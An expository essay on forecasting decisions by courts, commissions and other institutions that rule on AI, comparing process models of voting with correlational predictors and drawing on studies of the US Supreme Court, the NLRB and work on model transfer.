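# Predicting what institutions will decide about AI: models of the decision process and correlates of the outcome

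## Two ways to predict an institution's decision

Courts, legislatures, regulators, standards committees and company boards all make decisions as groups, and people outside them often want to know those decisions in advance. A company that sells an AI system would like to know whether a regulator will sue it, and a government would like to know what a technical committee will write into a safety standard. Political scientists and legal scholars have long tried to forecast such decisions, mostly in courts and legislatures, which publish their votes. Their methods differ in how much of the institution they represent.

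A *process model* derives the decision from who the members are, what each of them wants, what question they face, and the *decision rule*, which is the formal or informal rule that combines their positions into one outcome (majority, unanimity, a negotiated compromise). A *correlational predictor* is a rule fitted to past decisions that maps observable features to outcomes without representing how the members decide. The simplest is a historical rate. If a commission has brought half of the cases of a given kind, the predicted chance that it will bring the next one is 50%. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a more elaborate predictor, which uses 1,501 columns of data on features such as the issue, the court the case came from and the month of argument.

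The choice between the two starts to matter when an institution changes. A *composition change* is a change in who holds the seats or in how many seats there are. A *norm change* is a change in how members turn their views into a decision. It can happen even if the members stay the same, as when a committee that used to talk until everyone agreed starts taking votes. *Transfer* is how well a predictor built under one set of conditions performs under another. A process model is attractive because a forecaster can put in the new member or rule and recompute. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) makes this argument about economic policy, but recomputing only helps if the forecaster knows what has changed.

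### The range between them

Economists call process models "structural" and usually contrast them with "reduced-form" methods, which estimate the effect of an input on an outcome without estimating the behavior in between. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, call this a false dichotomy. A reduced form originally meant a structural model rearranged so that everything the model explains is on the left of the equations and everything it takes as given is on the right. Canen and Ramsay's example is two countries that each arm in response to the other. A researcher can estimate how strongly each reacts to its rival, or only the total effect of one country's characteristics on its own arms, which includes the effect of the rival's reactions.

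Voting research has its own mixture of the two in the *ideal point*, the position on a policy scale that a member likes best. Nobody observes an ideal point. Analysts estimate it from past votes, which makes it a summary of correlations, but they do so inside a model of how people vote. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, set out a standard version. A yes vote leads to one policy and a no vote to another. Each legislator loses utility with the square of the distance between the resulting policy and their ideal point, plus some random noise, and votes for whichever option comes out better. The chance of a yes is then

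P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βθ)),

where θ is the legislator's ideal point, and α and β depend on the bill: where its two outcomes lie and how noisy the vote is. A legislator exactly halfway between the two outcomes votes yes half the time. The ideal points can carry over to the next bill, but α and β cannot, so a forecaster has to place a new bill on the scale by some other means before anyone has voted on it.

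Katz and his coauthors predict each justice's vote with a random forest, an average over many decision trees fitted to past votes, and then count the predicted votes to get the outcome. Their method uses correlations to predict the justices' votes and an explicit decision rule to predict the Court's decision. Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, modeled the justices as a group using only how often each pair agreed. Their model doesn't include what any justice wants, yet it reproduced the frequency of every split from 5–4 to 9–0 to within about 10%.

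### Five commissioners and one case

Suppose a five-seat commission, like the US Federal Trade Commission, must vote on whether to bring a case against an AI company. Two commissioners are keen and will each vote yes with probability 0.9. Two are reluctant, at 0.1 each, and one is undecided, at 0.5. (In the formula above, if the yes outcome lies at 1, the no outcome at 0 and the noise has scale 1, these commissioners have ideal points of 1.6, −0.6 and 0.5 respectively.) They vote independently, and a majority decides.

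Start with the four commissioners other than the undecided one. The probability that exactly two of them vote yes has three parts:

- both keen members and neither reluctant one: 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.6561
- one of each: 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324
- both reluctant members and neither keen one: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The probability of exactly two yes votes is therefore 0.6886. Similar sums give 0.1476 for exactly three and 0.0081 for all four. The commission brings the case if at least three of the four vote yes, or if exactly two do and the undecided member joins them. The probability of this is 0.1476 + 0.0081 + 0.5 × 0.6886 = 0.50. Suppose the historical rate is also 50%, so a forecaster with a process model and one with only the commission's record make the same prediction.

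Now one keen commissioner leaves and a reluctant one takes the seat. Of the four members other than the undecided one, one has a 0.9 probability of voting yes and three have a probability of 0.1. The probability of exactly two yes votes among them falls to 0.2214, of three to 0.0244, and of four to 0.0009. The chance of a case is 0.0244 + 0.0009 + 0.5 × 0.2214 = 0.136. A forecaster with the process model changes one member's probability and gets 13.6%. The historical rate is still 50% and will fall only as the new commission makes more decisions.

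If the original five members are back but the chair adopts an unwritten rule not to bring a case without four votes, the probability of a case is 0.0081 + 0.5 × 0.1476 = 0.082. The first term is the chance that all four members other than the undecided one vote yes. The second is the chance that exactly three of them do and the undecided member joins them. A process model that still assumes majority rule gives 50%, as does the historical rate, so both are about 42 percentage points too high.

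| Situation | True chance | Process model with majority rule | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five, majority rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One keen member replaced by a reluctant one | 13.6% | 13.6% | 50% |
| Original five, four votes needed | 8.2% | 50% | 50% |

The 13.6% depends on having the right number for the newcomer, who may never have voted on a similar question. That number has to come from something that correlates with votes, such as party. *Partisan Balance with Bite*, an article on US agencies that must reserve seats for both parties, cites work by Daniel Ho showing that a commissioner's party strongly predicts votes at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), even after allowing for the appointing president's party. Party affiliation therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for a new member, which can be revised once the member has cast some votes.

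The example's assumption that votes are independent is unrealistic. Lee and his coauthors found that, across 18 periods of stable membership, an average of 36% of the Supreme Court's votes were unanimous. For the bench of 1994 to 2005, they calculated that independent voting would produce unanimity about 1% of the time. Justices read the same briefs and influence one another. The group may also have a habit of agreeing. Lee (2017) later modeled 36 justices in *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* and found a stronger pull toward unanimity among justices who had served together than among those who had not.

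Suppose the five commissioners' votes all follow the strength of the case. The keen members support everything except the weakest tenth of cases, the undecided member supports the strongest half, and the reluctant members support only the strongest tenth. Each commissioner is as likely to vote yes as before, but the share of votes that are unanimous rises from under 1% to 20%. The chance of a case changes much less. It is 50% with the original five, 10% after the replacement, and 10% under the four-vote rule. Whether a proposal passes now depends on one person's support. This *pivotal member* is the third most willing commissioner under majority rule and the fourth most willing under the four-vote rule.

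When members' votes depend more strongly on one another, the voting rule can become irrelevant. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the limiting case, in which everyone always votes the same way. The group then says yes exactly as often as any one member would, regardless of how many members there are or whether a yes takes three votes or four. So a forecaster who hears of a new voting threshold should also ask how often the members split.

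Some voting thresholds are unwritten. The US National Labor Relations Board has five seats, and by custom it overturns its own precedents only when three members vote to do so. The custom appears in neither the statute nor the board's rules, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *The Practical (and Legal) Implications of the NLRB’s Unwritten “Three-Vote Rule”*. It makes no difference when all five seats are filled, because three votes are a majority anyway. In January 2026, however, the board had three members, two Republicans and one Democratic appointee. The Republicans could have outvoted the Democratic appointee, but they applied a Biden-era precedent "in the absence of a three-member majority to overrule it." The board kept to the custom until a fourth member took office on August 17, according to another law firm's note, Frantz Ward's *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table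 Is Set for Reconsideration* (2026). In September the enlarged Republican majority overturned its first precedent, as Law360 reported in *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

A process model that assumed simple majority rule would have predicted reversals starting in January. Decisions by a full board could not have exposed the mistake, because the custom and majority rule give the same results when every seat is filled. Forecasters also need to know that the custom covers only decisions in individual cases and leaves the board free to make new regulations with two votes, as a former chair of the board pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Just Two NLRB Member Votes Suffice to Change Rules* (2026).

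### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of outcomes a forecaster predicts correctly. It means little without a *baseline*, a trivial forecast that a useful model must beat. Katz and his coauthors correctly predicted 70.2% of Supreme Court outcomes across two centuries. Guessing whichever outcome had been more common in the previous ten years would have been right 67.5% of the time.

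The baseline's accuracy depends on which past cases it counts. Lawyers' usual rule of thumb is that the Court reverses the lower court, which it did in 63% of cases over the 35 terms before the study. But for most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, so a forecaster who counted every past case would still predict "affirm" today. The ten-year window does better, partly because the researchers chose its length with hindsight to make the baseline as hard to beat as they could.

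The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A low score can still be poor if the outcome is rare. If a commission brings one in ten possible cases, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, so a sophisticated model that scores 0.10 does worse than the constant forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked language models to forecast prediction-market questions from the wording alone. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the more recent questions, while always giving the overall frequency of yes answers scored about 0.216. The Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses for a similar test, expresses such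 a gap as a percentage improvement over the baseline, which here is between 11% and 15%.

In the five-commissioner example, a forecaster who stays at 50% after the replacement scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who switches to 13.6% can expect to score 0.118 on average, but any single case will score 0.018 if the commission doesn't sue or 0.746 if it does. We therefore need a series of decisions to tell which forecaster is better.

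When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how strict a rule should be, researchers place the possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose three equally powerful governments want 0, 50 and 100. A process model for bargaining might weight each position by its *salience*, how much that government cares about the issue relative to other issues. With saliences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the predicted compromise is 75. If the governments settle on 60, the model's error is 15 points, compared with 10 for a baseline that always predicts the midpoint.

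### Regulators, committees and boards

The Supreme Court gives forecasters 70 to 90 opinions a term and about 700 individual votes. Few institutions have made nearly that many decisions about AI. If a regulator has decided ten AI matters and acted in five, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate of action runs from 19% to 81%. With forty out of eighty, it would narrow to roughly 39% to 61%. Change is also hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose the five commissioners adopt their four-vote rule and then turn down three cases in a row. At the old rate of 50%, that would still happen by chance one time in eight, so a forecaster couldn't be confident that the rate had fallen.

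Votes are also harder to obtain for regulators, where they are often expensive to collect, unavailable or nonexistent (Ho, 2010, *Measuring Agency Preferences*). The FCC is an exception, with 94,693 votes by 46 commissioners between 1965 and 2006, and Ho used them to test expert ratings as a substitute. He asked communications experts to rate the commissioners' regulatory philosophies and compared the ratings with ideal points estimated from the votes. The two largely agreed, which is encouraging for research on bodies without voting records, though some experts appeared to have manipulated their answers. The systematic differences may have arisen because experts credited chairs with whatever their commissions produced, or because chairs had power that their votes don't reflect.

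That power is *agenda selection*, the process that determines which questions reach the institution. In a study of US federal commissions, Phillips found that most have a strong chair, who directs the staff and decides which items get a vote. A majority that wants a rule cannot pass it if the chair never lets the staff draft it. In the five-commissioner example, the case was already before the commission, but an outside forecaster would first have to estimate the chance of its getting there. Courts also select their cases. The Supreme Court took about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990 and fewer than 90 afterward, and Katz and his coauthors think this was probably because its norms changed.

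A change in norms is hard to identify even from public votes. The Benton Institute's *The Partisan FCC* reports that 47% of FCC votes on major orders were unanimous under Tom Wheeler, chair in the mid-2010s, compared with 58% to 65% under earlier chairs. The members may have lost a habit of compromise, but they may equally have been more partisan to begin with, or Wheeler may have brought them more divisive orders.

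Standards committees and company boards differ even more from a court. A standards committee typically works toward consensus, and someone has to judge when it has been reached. Much of the bargaining is over before any formal ballot. A company board meets in private and rarely publishes how its directors voted. It may also be able to change its own size or fill its own vacancies, so a forecaster may have to predict the board's membership, which a process model takes as given.

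## Why a process model might survive a change, and why it might not

The main argument for process models comes from economics, where forecasters have long worried that a relation fitted to past data will fail when a government changes its policy. Haavelmo (1944) gave the classic illustration in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. Anyone driving on that road can use the record, but it may fail as soon as a part of the engine wears out, and it can't be used to predict the new speeds. Haavelmo called a relation more *autonomous* the more it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. The physics of friction is much more autonomous than the relation between pedal and speed.

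Robert Lucas extended the worry to people's expectations in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). For some years after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government relies on this pattern and raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, led economists toward models that start from people's aims and constraints, which they assumed a change of policy would not alter.

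It isn't obvious what should stay the same when conditions change. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Haavelmo suggested that the link between the past and a future "under a new economic regime" may be a parameter rather than the expected outcome for given inputs. Another participant couldn't see the difference. In the simplest case, where y = βx, the right-hand side is the expected value of y, so for a given x, neither β nor that expected value can change without the other. In voting, though, a parameter such as a legislator's ideal point can stay the same while her share of yes votes falls, because the leadership has started to bring up more extreme bills.

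### Four premises

Applied to an institution, the argument needs four premises:

1. The members' preferences, the agenda and the decision rule produce the outcome.
2. Changing one of these leaves the others as they were.
3. A forecaster can measure each of them before the change.
4. The decision rule in the model is the one the members really use.

If all four hold, the recomputed forecast should be about as good as the old one. Each of them can fail.

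Decisions usually depend on more than preferences, agenda and rule. For example, a regulator that is short of lawyers will drop cases its members want to bring. A model that leaves out the shortage will estimate that the members are more reluctant to bring cases than they are, but its forecasts will stay fairly accurate while the budget is steady. If the budget then doubles, the model will still be using those estimates and will predict too few cases.

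The Lucas critique is also a reason to doubt that the other parts of the process stay the same when one part changes. Suppose a board receives 100 applications a year and approves the strongest 60. Some new members join, and the new majority would approve only the strongest 30. A process model that applies the new majority's standard to the old applications predicts an approval rate of 30%. But the applicants also know who has joined, and those with the weakest 50 applications don't file. The board approves 30 of the remaining 50, which is 60%, the same as before. The process model is wrong because it left out the applicants' response, and the historical rate is right only by accident. A new chair causes a similar problem, since one appointment changes both a vote and the agenda.

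Measurement is often the weakest point of a process model. Party becomes a poor guide to a newcomer's votes when a president starts choosing a different sort of nominee. Outsiders may learn of an unwritten rule only after the members have applied it. So in practice the forecaster has to learn from the first few decisions after the change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, analyzed a similar problem for linear regression, in which a forecaster has plenty of data from before a change, several candidate models fitted to those data, and a few cases from after it. They proved that the number of new cases needed to identify the best candidate is inversely proportional to the gap between the candidates' errors, and that no algorithm can avoid this.

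If the result for squared errors carries over to votes, ruling out a rival model that is off by 10 percentage points takes about sixteen times as many new decisions as ruling out one that is off by 40. When a commission takes up only a few AI cases a year, observers might soon be able to tell from its decisions that it has almost entirely stopped suing, but not that it has become slightly more cautious.

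A model with the wrong decision rule can still fit past data perfectly, as simple majority rule did for the US labor board while all its seats were full. To catch such an error, a forecaster can look for past cases where two candidate rules would have given different results, such as those with vacancies, recusals or ties.

### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the relation

Statisticians distinguish two ways in which new data can differ from old. In an *input shift* (usually called "covariate shift"), the mix of cases changes, but P(y | x), the probability of decision y given a case's features x, does not. In a *relation shift* ("concept shift" or "model shift"), P(y | x) itself changes. There is an input shift when a regulator starts getting complaints about chatbots instead of advertising, and a relation shift when it starts treating the same complaint more harshly.

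The same event can be either, depending on what the predictor counts as an input. Let m stand for the membership. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, m) · P(m | x), summed over the possible memberships m.

A predictor fitted only to the features of cases estimates the left-hand side, which averages over the memberships in the past data. When the members change, this average changes too, which is a relation shift. A process model represents P(y | x, m), so a new membership only changes the value of m. A correlational predictor can get part of this advantage by including the members' parties or past votes in its features.

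A change in norms alters P(y | x, m), which the process model relies on staying stable. The change is a change of input only if the norm is an adjustable part of the model.

| What changes | Predictor using case features only | Process model with members as inputs | Process model with members and norm as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of case | Input shift | Input shift | Input shift |
| The members | Relation shift | Input shift | Input shift |
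| The norm | Relation shift | Relation shift | Input shift |

A forecaster who knows an institution's members can calculate the effect of a voting threshold, but has to estimate how strongly a habit of consensus pulls them together. If that habit has never varied, there is no data from that institution on what happens without it. Adding members can also change how they bargain. The European Union's enlargement of 2004, which added ten governments, counts as a change in a bargaining model's inputs only if the larger group went on bargaining in the old way.

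Real changes often involve more than one kind of shift. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that when a hidden cause of both the features and the outcome changes, every kind of shift can occur at once. An institution's membership is a hidden cause of this kind in any model that leaves it out, because a new majority decides differently and also attracts different cases.

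### A test on choices between lotteries

Liang (2025) writes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that economists expect their models to predict less accurately than flexible algorithms but to be more portable. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected experiments in which people state the sure payment they would find as good as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10. The data cover 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group.

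Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two "black boxes," algorithms with no theory of choice built in. Expected utility theory weights the value of each prize by its probability and has one number to estimate, for aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory also allows that people may distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, and has four numbers to estimate. The black boxes were a random forest and a kernel regression, which gives the most weight to similar past examples.

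They define *transfer error* as a method's average error on a new pool after fitting it to other pools. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they also report two ratios:

- *Normalized transfer error* divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new pool itself.
- *Transfer deterioration* divides it by the error that the same method achieves when fitted to the new pool itself.

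Suppose a method fitted on one pool has an error of 6 on a new pool. If it had been fitted on the new pool, its error would have been 4, and the best method fitted there would have had an error of 3. The normalized transfer error is 6/3 = 2, and the transfer deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5. A value of 1 on either measure means that transferring the method added no error.

When fitted and tested within a single pool, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though prospect theory's error was on average only 6% above the random forest's. Expected utility's was 21% above. The researchers then fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another, for every pair. Normalized transfer error was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest at the 5th percentile, but at the 95th it was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. The two differed even more in transfer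 deterioration, so refitting to the new pool helps a black box more than a theory. Fitting to three pools instead of one narrowed the gap.

The black boxes did worse only when the lotteries changed. Andrews and colleagues compared the methods on 30 samples from one study of different countries, 29 of which used the same 27 lotteries (the other used 23 of them). The ranges of transfer error were almost identical for all the methods, which suggests that the black boxes' worse performance elsewhere didn't come from fitting quirks of particular subject pools.

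They explain why with a toy example. Expected utility theory and a decision tree are each fitted to a single answer, that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3. Both then predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, which the new subjects value at $11. The theory predicts a little under $11. The tree predicts $3 because it was trained only on that answer. In the real data, the random forest did especially badly after training on the three pools where every lottery had the same pair of prizes. A simple rule fitted to the results puts its error at about 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases and 1.4 times in the rest.

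The subjects were individuals valuing lotteries, and they didn't have to persuade colleagues or win votes, so any lesson for institutions is an inference. That inference favors process models less than the headline numbers suggest. Testing a model on the same lotteries in a different country resembles replacing the members of a committee that keeps hearing the same sort of case. Prospect theory had little or no advantage in that test, because it had no information about the new subjects. Its advantage came from predicting how people would value new lotteries. By analogy, a process model should help after an institution's membership changes only if the forecaster knows something about the new members. It may help more when a familiar institution faces an unfamiliar question, as many regulators now do with AI.

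The ranges are also valid only if the new pool is a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues note that the periods before and after a policy change probably don't meet this condition. To estimate how well a method survives such a change, they would need data from before and after many earlier changes. For an institution, these would be changes in membership, and most bodies that decide about AI haven't been doing so long enough to have had many.

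### Do causes transfer better than correlates?

The preference for process models rests on a broader belief that causes are more stable than correlates. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this belief on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was already divided into domains, so they could train models on some and test them on another. They sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as clearly causal, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal" because it results from the disease. The clearly causal features were usually a small minority, such as 8 of 54 in a voting task.

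In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the original domain and the new one, within the margin of error. In 7 of the 16, models restricted to clearly causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy than the models that used every feature when moved to the new domain. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them, although those features were of little use alone. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relations did not beat ordinary ones trained on the arguably causal features.

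The one exception was a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Some models did better on it without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That feature is almost certainly a cause of whether students answer correctly, so this exception doesn't favor causal models either.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory that causal prediction is guaranteed to perform well in the worst case if the features include every direct cause and the mechanism stays the same. But they think real datasets seldom meet these conditions, which are close to the first two premises above. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities are often narrower than people suppose. For instance, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

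Their causal predictors were mostly the same flexible algorithms with a shorter list of inputs. They weren't process models, because they included no theory of how those inputs combine. But the results are still evidence against discarding a correlate simply because it isn't a cause. If a regulator hires trial lawyers shortly before it sues, the hiring is a result of a decision it has more or less made. A forecaster should use that signal until something like a hiring freeze makes it unreliable, since the regulator could then decide to sue without hiring anyone.

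Reddy and colleagues accept the finding and attribute it to hidden causes. They argue that correlates improve predictions because they carry information about causes that nobody recorded. In one of their examples, the outcome rises with a feature within every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down because an unobserved cause differs between settings. Methods designed to find relations common to all settings made the same mistake. Adding a feature that tracks the hidden cause improved the predictions, even though that feature didn't cause the outcome.

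Other researchers blame the tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are meant to test, so ordinary fitting looks safer than it is. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averaging over a mixed set of test cases can hide failures on some of them. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts an institution's routine decisions well could be wrong about most of its contested ones.

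*CAFE* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its method uses approximate causal knowledge to guide the construction of features, without excluding other features. When the inputs were perturbed, the method lost roughly a quarter to a third as much performance as its strongest correlation-based rivals. But the perturbations were designed to leave the causal mechanism intact, which assumes the point in dispute. The more informative test used real differences between US states and between years. The method kept between 91% and 95% of its original performance, while one rival did worse than a model using the raw data in two of the three shifts.

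Kostin and colleagues suggest how these results fit together. They write that ordinary fitting often predicts best because the available data don't reveal which relations are stable, and because the stable ones may predict poorly on their own. Causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large. If that holds for institutions, a forecaster should keep every useful correlate when one member of nine is replaced by someone similar, but a model of what each member wants becomes more useful when a majority is replaced.

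### When prediction alone does better

In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, Northcott (2017) argues that forecasters should often give up on causal structure if predicting well requires it. One of his two cases is the 2012 US presidential election. Several forecasters called all 50 states and the District of Columbia correctly by combining and adjusting opinion polls, which record how people intend to vote but don't explain why. On the morning of the election, bookmakers still gave the loser, Mitt Romney, about an 18% chance of winning.

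Rival "fundamentals" models predict elections from supposed causes such as economic growth and incumbency. On one estimate, the best of them missed the incumbent party's share of the vote by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, or about 5 points on the gap between the candidates, and they got the winner wrong many times. One model used GDP growth and the president's approval rating, while another used disposable income and military deaths abroad. When models with different causes predict about equally well, their accuracy is poor evidence that any of them includes the right ones. This applies to process models of institutions too. A story about who wants what can be persuasive even if it predicts nothing, and Northcott would give it no credit until it has passed some test.

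His other case is weather forecasting. The models start from the laws of fluid motion, but forecasters add terms by trial and error. When the European forecasting center added the drag of mountains on the wind, a realistic setting for the mountains' height produced too little drag, so the modelers doubled the setting. They also tried including the interaction between ocean and atmosphere, but dropped it because the results were slightly worse.

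Both cases are closer to a process model than Northcott's label suggests. Someone who aggregates polls measures what voters want and then applies the rule that turns votes into a winner, state by state. This leaves out only an explanation of the voters' preferences, and a process model of a commission usually doesn't explain its members' preferences either. Weather models still include the physics. But these forecasters also had far more fresh data, with thousands of polls in a single campaign and more than 10 million weather observations a day. For a five-member commission, the closest equivalent to a poll may be a few speeches and dissents.

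Northcott admits that this kind of success is hard to carry over to new cases. A serious poll aggregator has to build a new model for each election, and doing well once hasn't guaranteed doing well again. Pollsters also have to guess who will turn out, partly from past elections, and reweight their samples to match. He traces the polling errors in the 2015 and 2017 British general elections to this reweighting.

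## The US Supreme Court: one unchanged bench, then two centuries of changing ones

Between August 1994 and September 2005, the same nine justices sat on the US Supreme Court. This was nearly ideal for forecasting from past decisions, because the same bench had decided hundreds of cases by public vote. Two political scientists and two law professors ran the Supreme Court Forecasting Project during this period, a "friendly interdisciplinary competition" in the words of its website at Washington University in St. Louis. A statistical model and a group of legal experts each tried to predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2002.

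### The contest over the 2002 term

Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, explain that they built the model from all 628 cases that these justices had already decided. They recorded six features of each case:

- the federal circuit it came from
- the issue area
- the type of petitioner (the side asking the Court to overturn the ruling below), such as an employer or the United States
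- the type of respondent (the other side)
- whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner raised the constitutionality of a law or practice

They chose these features because they were available before oral argument and plausibly related to votes. No particular theory of judging called for them.

The researchers fitted eleven classification trees, each a chain of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. One tree predicted whether the decision would be unanimously liberal, and another whether it would be unanimously conservative. If exactly one of them predicted yes, that unanimous decision was the forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes was the forecast. Some justices' trees used the predicted votes of other justices as inputs. Katz and colleagues' later random forest also predicts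 votes first and then counts them.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree began with the direction of the ruling below. If that ruling was liberal, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse, without considering any other feature. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a federal appeals court had upheld the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school, which the researchers coded as a liberal ruling on civil rights. The tree therefore predicted a vote to reverse, but O'Connor voted to affirm. The tree made the same prediction in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, on the university's undergraduate admissions, and was correct. The law school considered race as part of reading each application, while the undergraduate college automatically awarded points for it. O'Connor accepted the first practice and rejected the second. Because the two cases were identical on all six features, no tree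 built on those features could have predicted both votes.

If the ruling in *Grutter* had been conservative, the tree would have gone on to other features, including the circuit. The tree predicted that O'Connor would affirm conservative rulings from the Second Circuit, which covers New York. Martin and colleagues warn against concluding that such a ruling would cause her to affirm. The pattern probably came from how the Court chose its cases. If so, the justices could have ended it by accepting different appeals from New York, even if O'Connor's views had stayed the same.

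The competing forecasts came from 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Of these 83 people, 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted cases in their own fields, usually two or three people to a case, and could use any information they liked. Their predictions, like those from the trees, had to be made before oral argument. The Court heard 76 cases that term. The researchers dropped eight, mostly because the Court had dismissed them or the outcome was too ambiguous to code.

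| Share predicted correctly | Trees | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 75.0% (51 of 68) | 59.1% (101 of 171) |
| Individual votes | 66.7% (400 of 600) | 67.9% (1,015 of 1,494) |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in accuracy on case outcomes (p = 0.025), but that calculation treats every expert's forecast separately. Martin and colleagues also scored the experts' majority view on each case, assuming that the seven tied cases would have split like the rest. That raised the experts' score to 64.7%, and the remaining gap could easily be luck (p = 0.26). A bug in the code also made the forecasts first posted on the website differ from those the trees implied, and the researchers had to replace them.

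A more serious omission is that the article compares the trees only with experts, not with a baseline of always predicting "reverse." Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014), in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, found that the annual share of reversals ranged from 50% to 77.5% between 1953 and 2013. In a term near the top of that range, always predicting "reverse" would have done as well as the trees.

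### Why the trees won with fewer correct votes

The experts were most accurate on the justices at the two ideological ends of the Court and least accurate on those in the middle. They did worst on O'Connor, who was usually the pivotal member. The trees did much better on her, and also on Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist.

Suppose O'Connor and four conservatives vote to reverse and four liberals vote to affirm. A forecaster who misjudges only O'Connor gets eight of the nine votes right but predicts the wrong winner. Another forecaster gets O'Connor right but misjudges two conservatives and two liberals. Those errors cancel, so this forecaster correctly predicts a 5–4 reversal with only five correct votes.

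The experts did better than the trees in technical cases about the powers of courts, though there were only eight of these. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether a defendant could move a certain kind of lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the trees predicted a 5–4 reversal. The answer probably depended on the wording of a statute, which none of the trees' six features recorded, and this is a plausible reason for the experts' advantage.

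The experts may also have done worse because they had to predict early. Epstein, in *Introduction to the Symposium*, reports that Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, correctly predicted 12 of the 16 cases she tried that term. She relied heavily on the oral arguments, which neither the trees nor the experts could use. But she chose which cases to predict and may have avoided the hard ones.

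In January 2006 Samuel Alito took O'Connor's seat. Her tree predicted only her own votes, so it became useless, and Alito had no Supreme Court votes from which to build a new one. Any colleague's tree that used O'Connor's predicted vote lost that input. Katz and colleagues point out that even a recusal was a problem, because the method was built for cases in which all nine of these justices took part.

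### A forest for every bench since 1816

Katz and colleagues designed a predictor to keep working through such changes. At the start of each term, they trained it on all earlier decisions, then used it for the whole term without further training. They did this for every term from 1816 to 2015, forecasting about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes. The predictor was correct for 71.9% of the votes and, as mentioned earlier, 70.2% of the outcomes.

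Two of the baselines below can be calculated from the total numbers of reversals and other outcomes. A forecaster who gave all past cases equal weight would have scored close to the "always affirm" figure.

| Baseline, 1816–2015 | Cases correct | Forest's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 40% | 30 points |
| Always "affirm" | 60% | 11 points |
| Most common outcome of the past ten terms | 67.5% | 2.7 points |

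The ten-term baseline predicted 66.2% of votes correctly, 5.7 points below the forest. In the most recent century, the forest led by nearly 5 points.

Many of the inputs describe the case, such as the issue, the parties, the court it came from and the reason the justices agreed to hear it. Others measure how often each justice has voted to reverse, taken the conservative side or dissented, and how these rates differ from the whole Court's. One feature measures how far the direction of the lower court's ruling is from the justice's usual direction. Another counts the time since oral argument, because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. That feature changes while a case is pending, so the final forecast uses information that the 2002 contestants didn't have.

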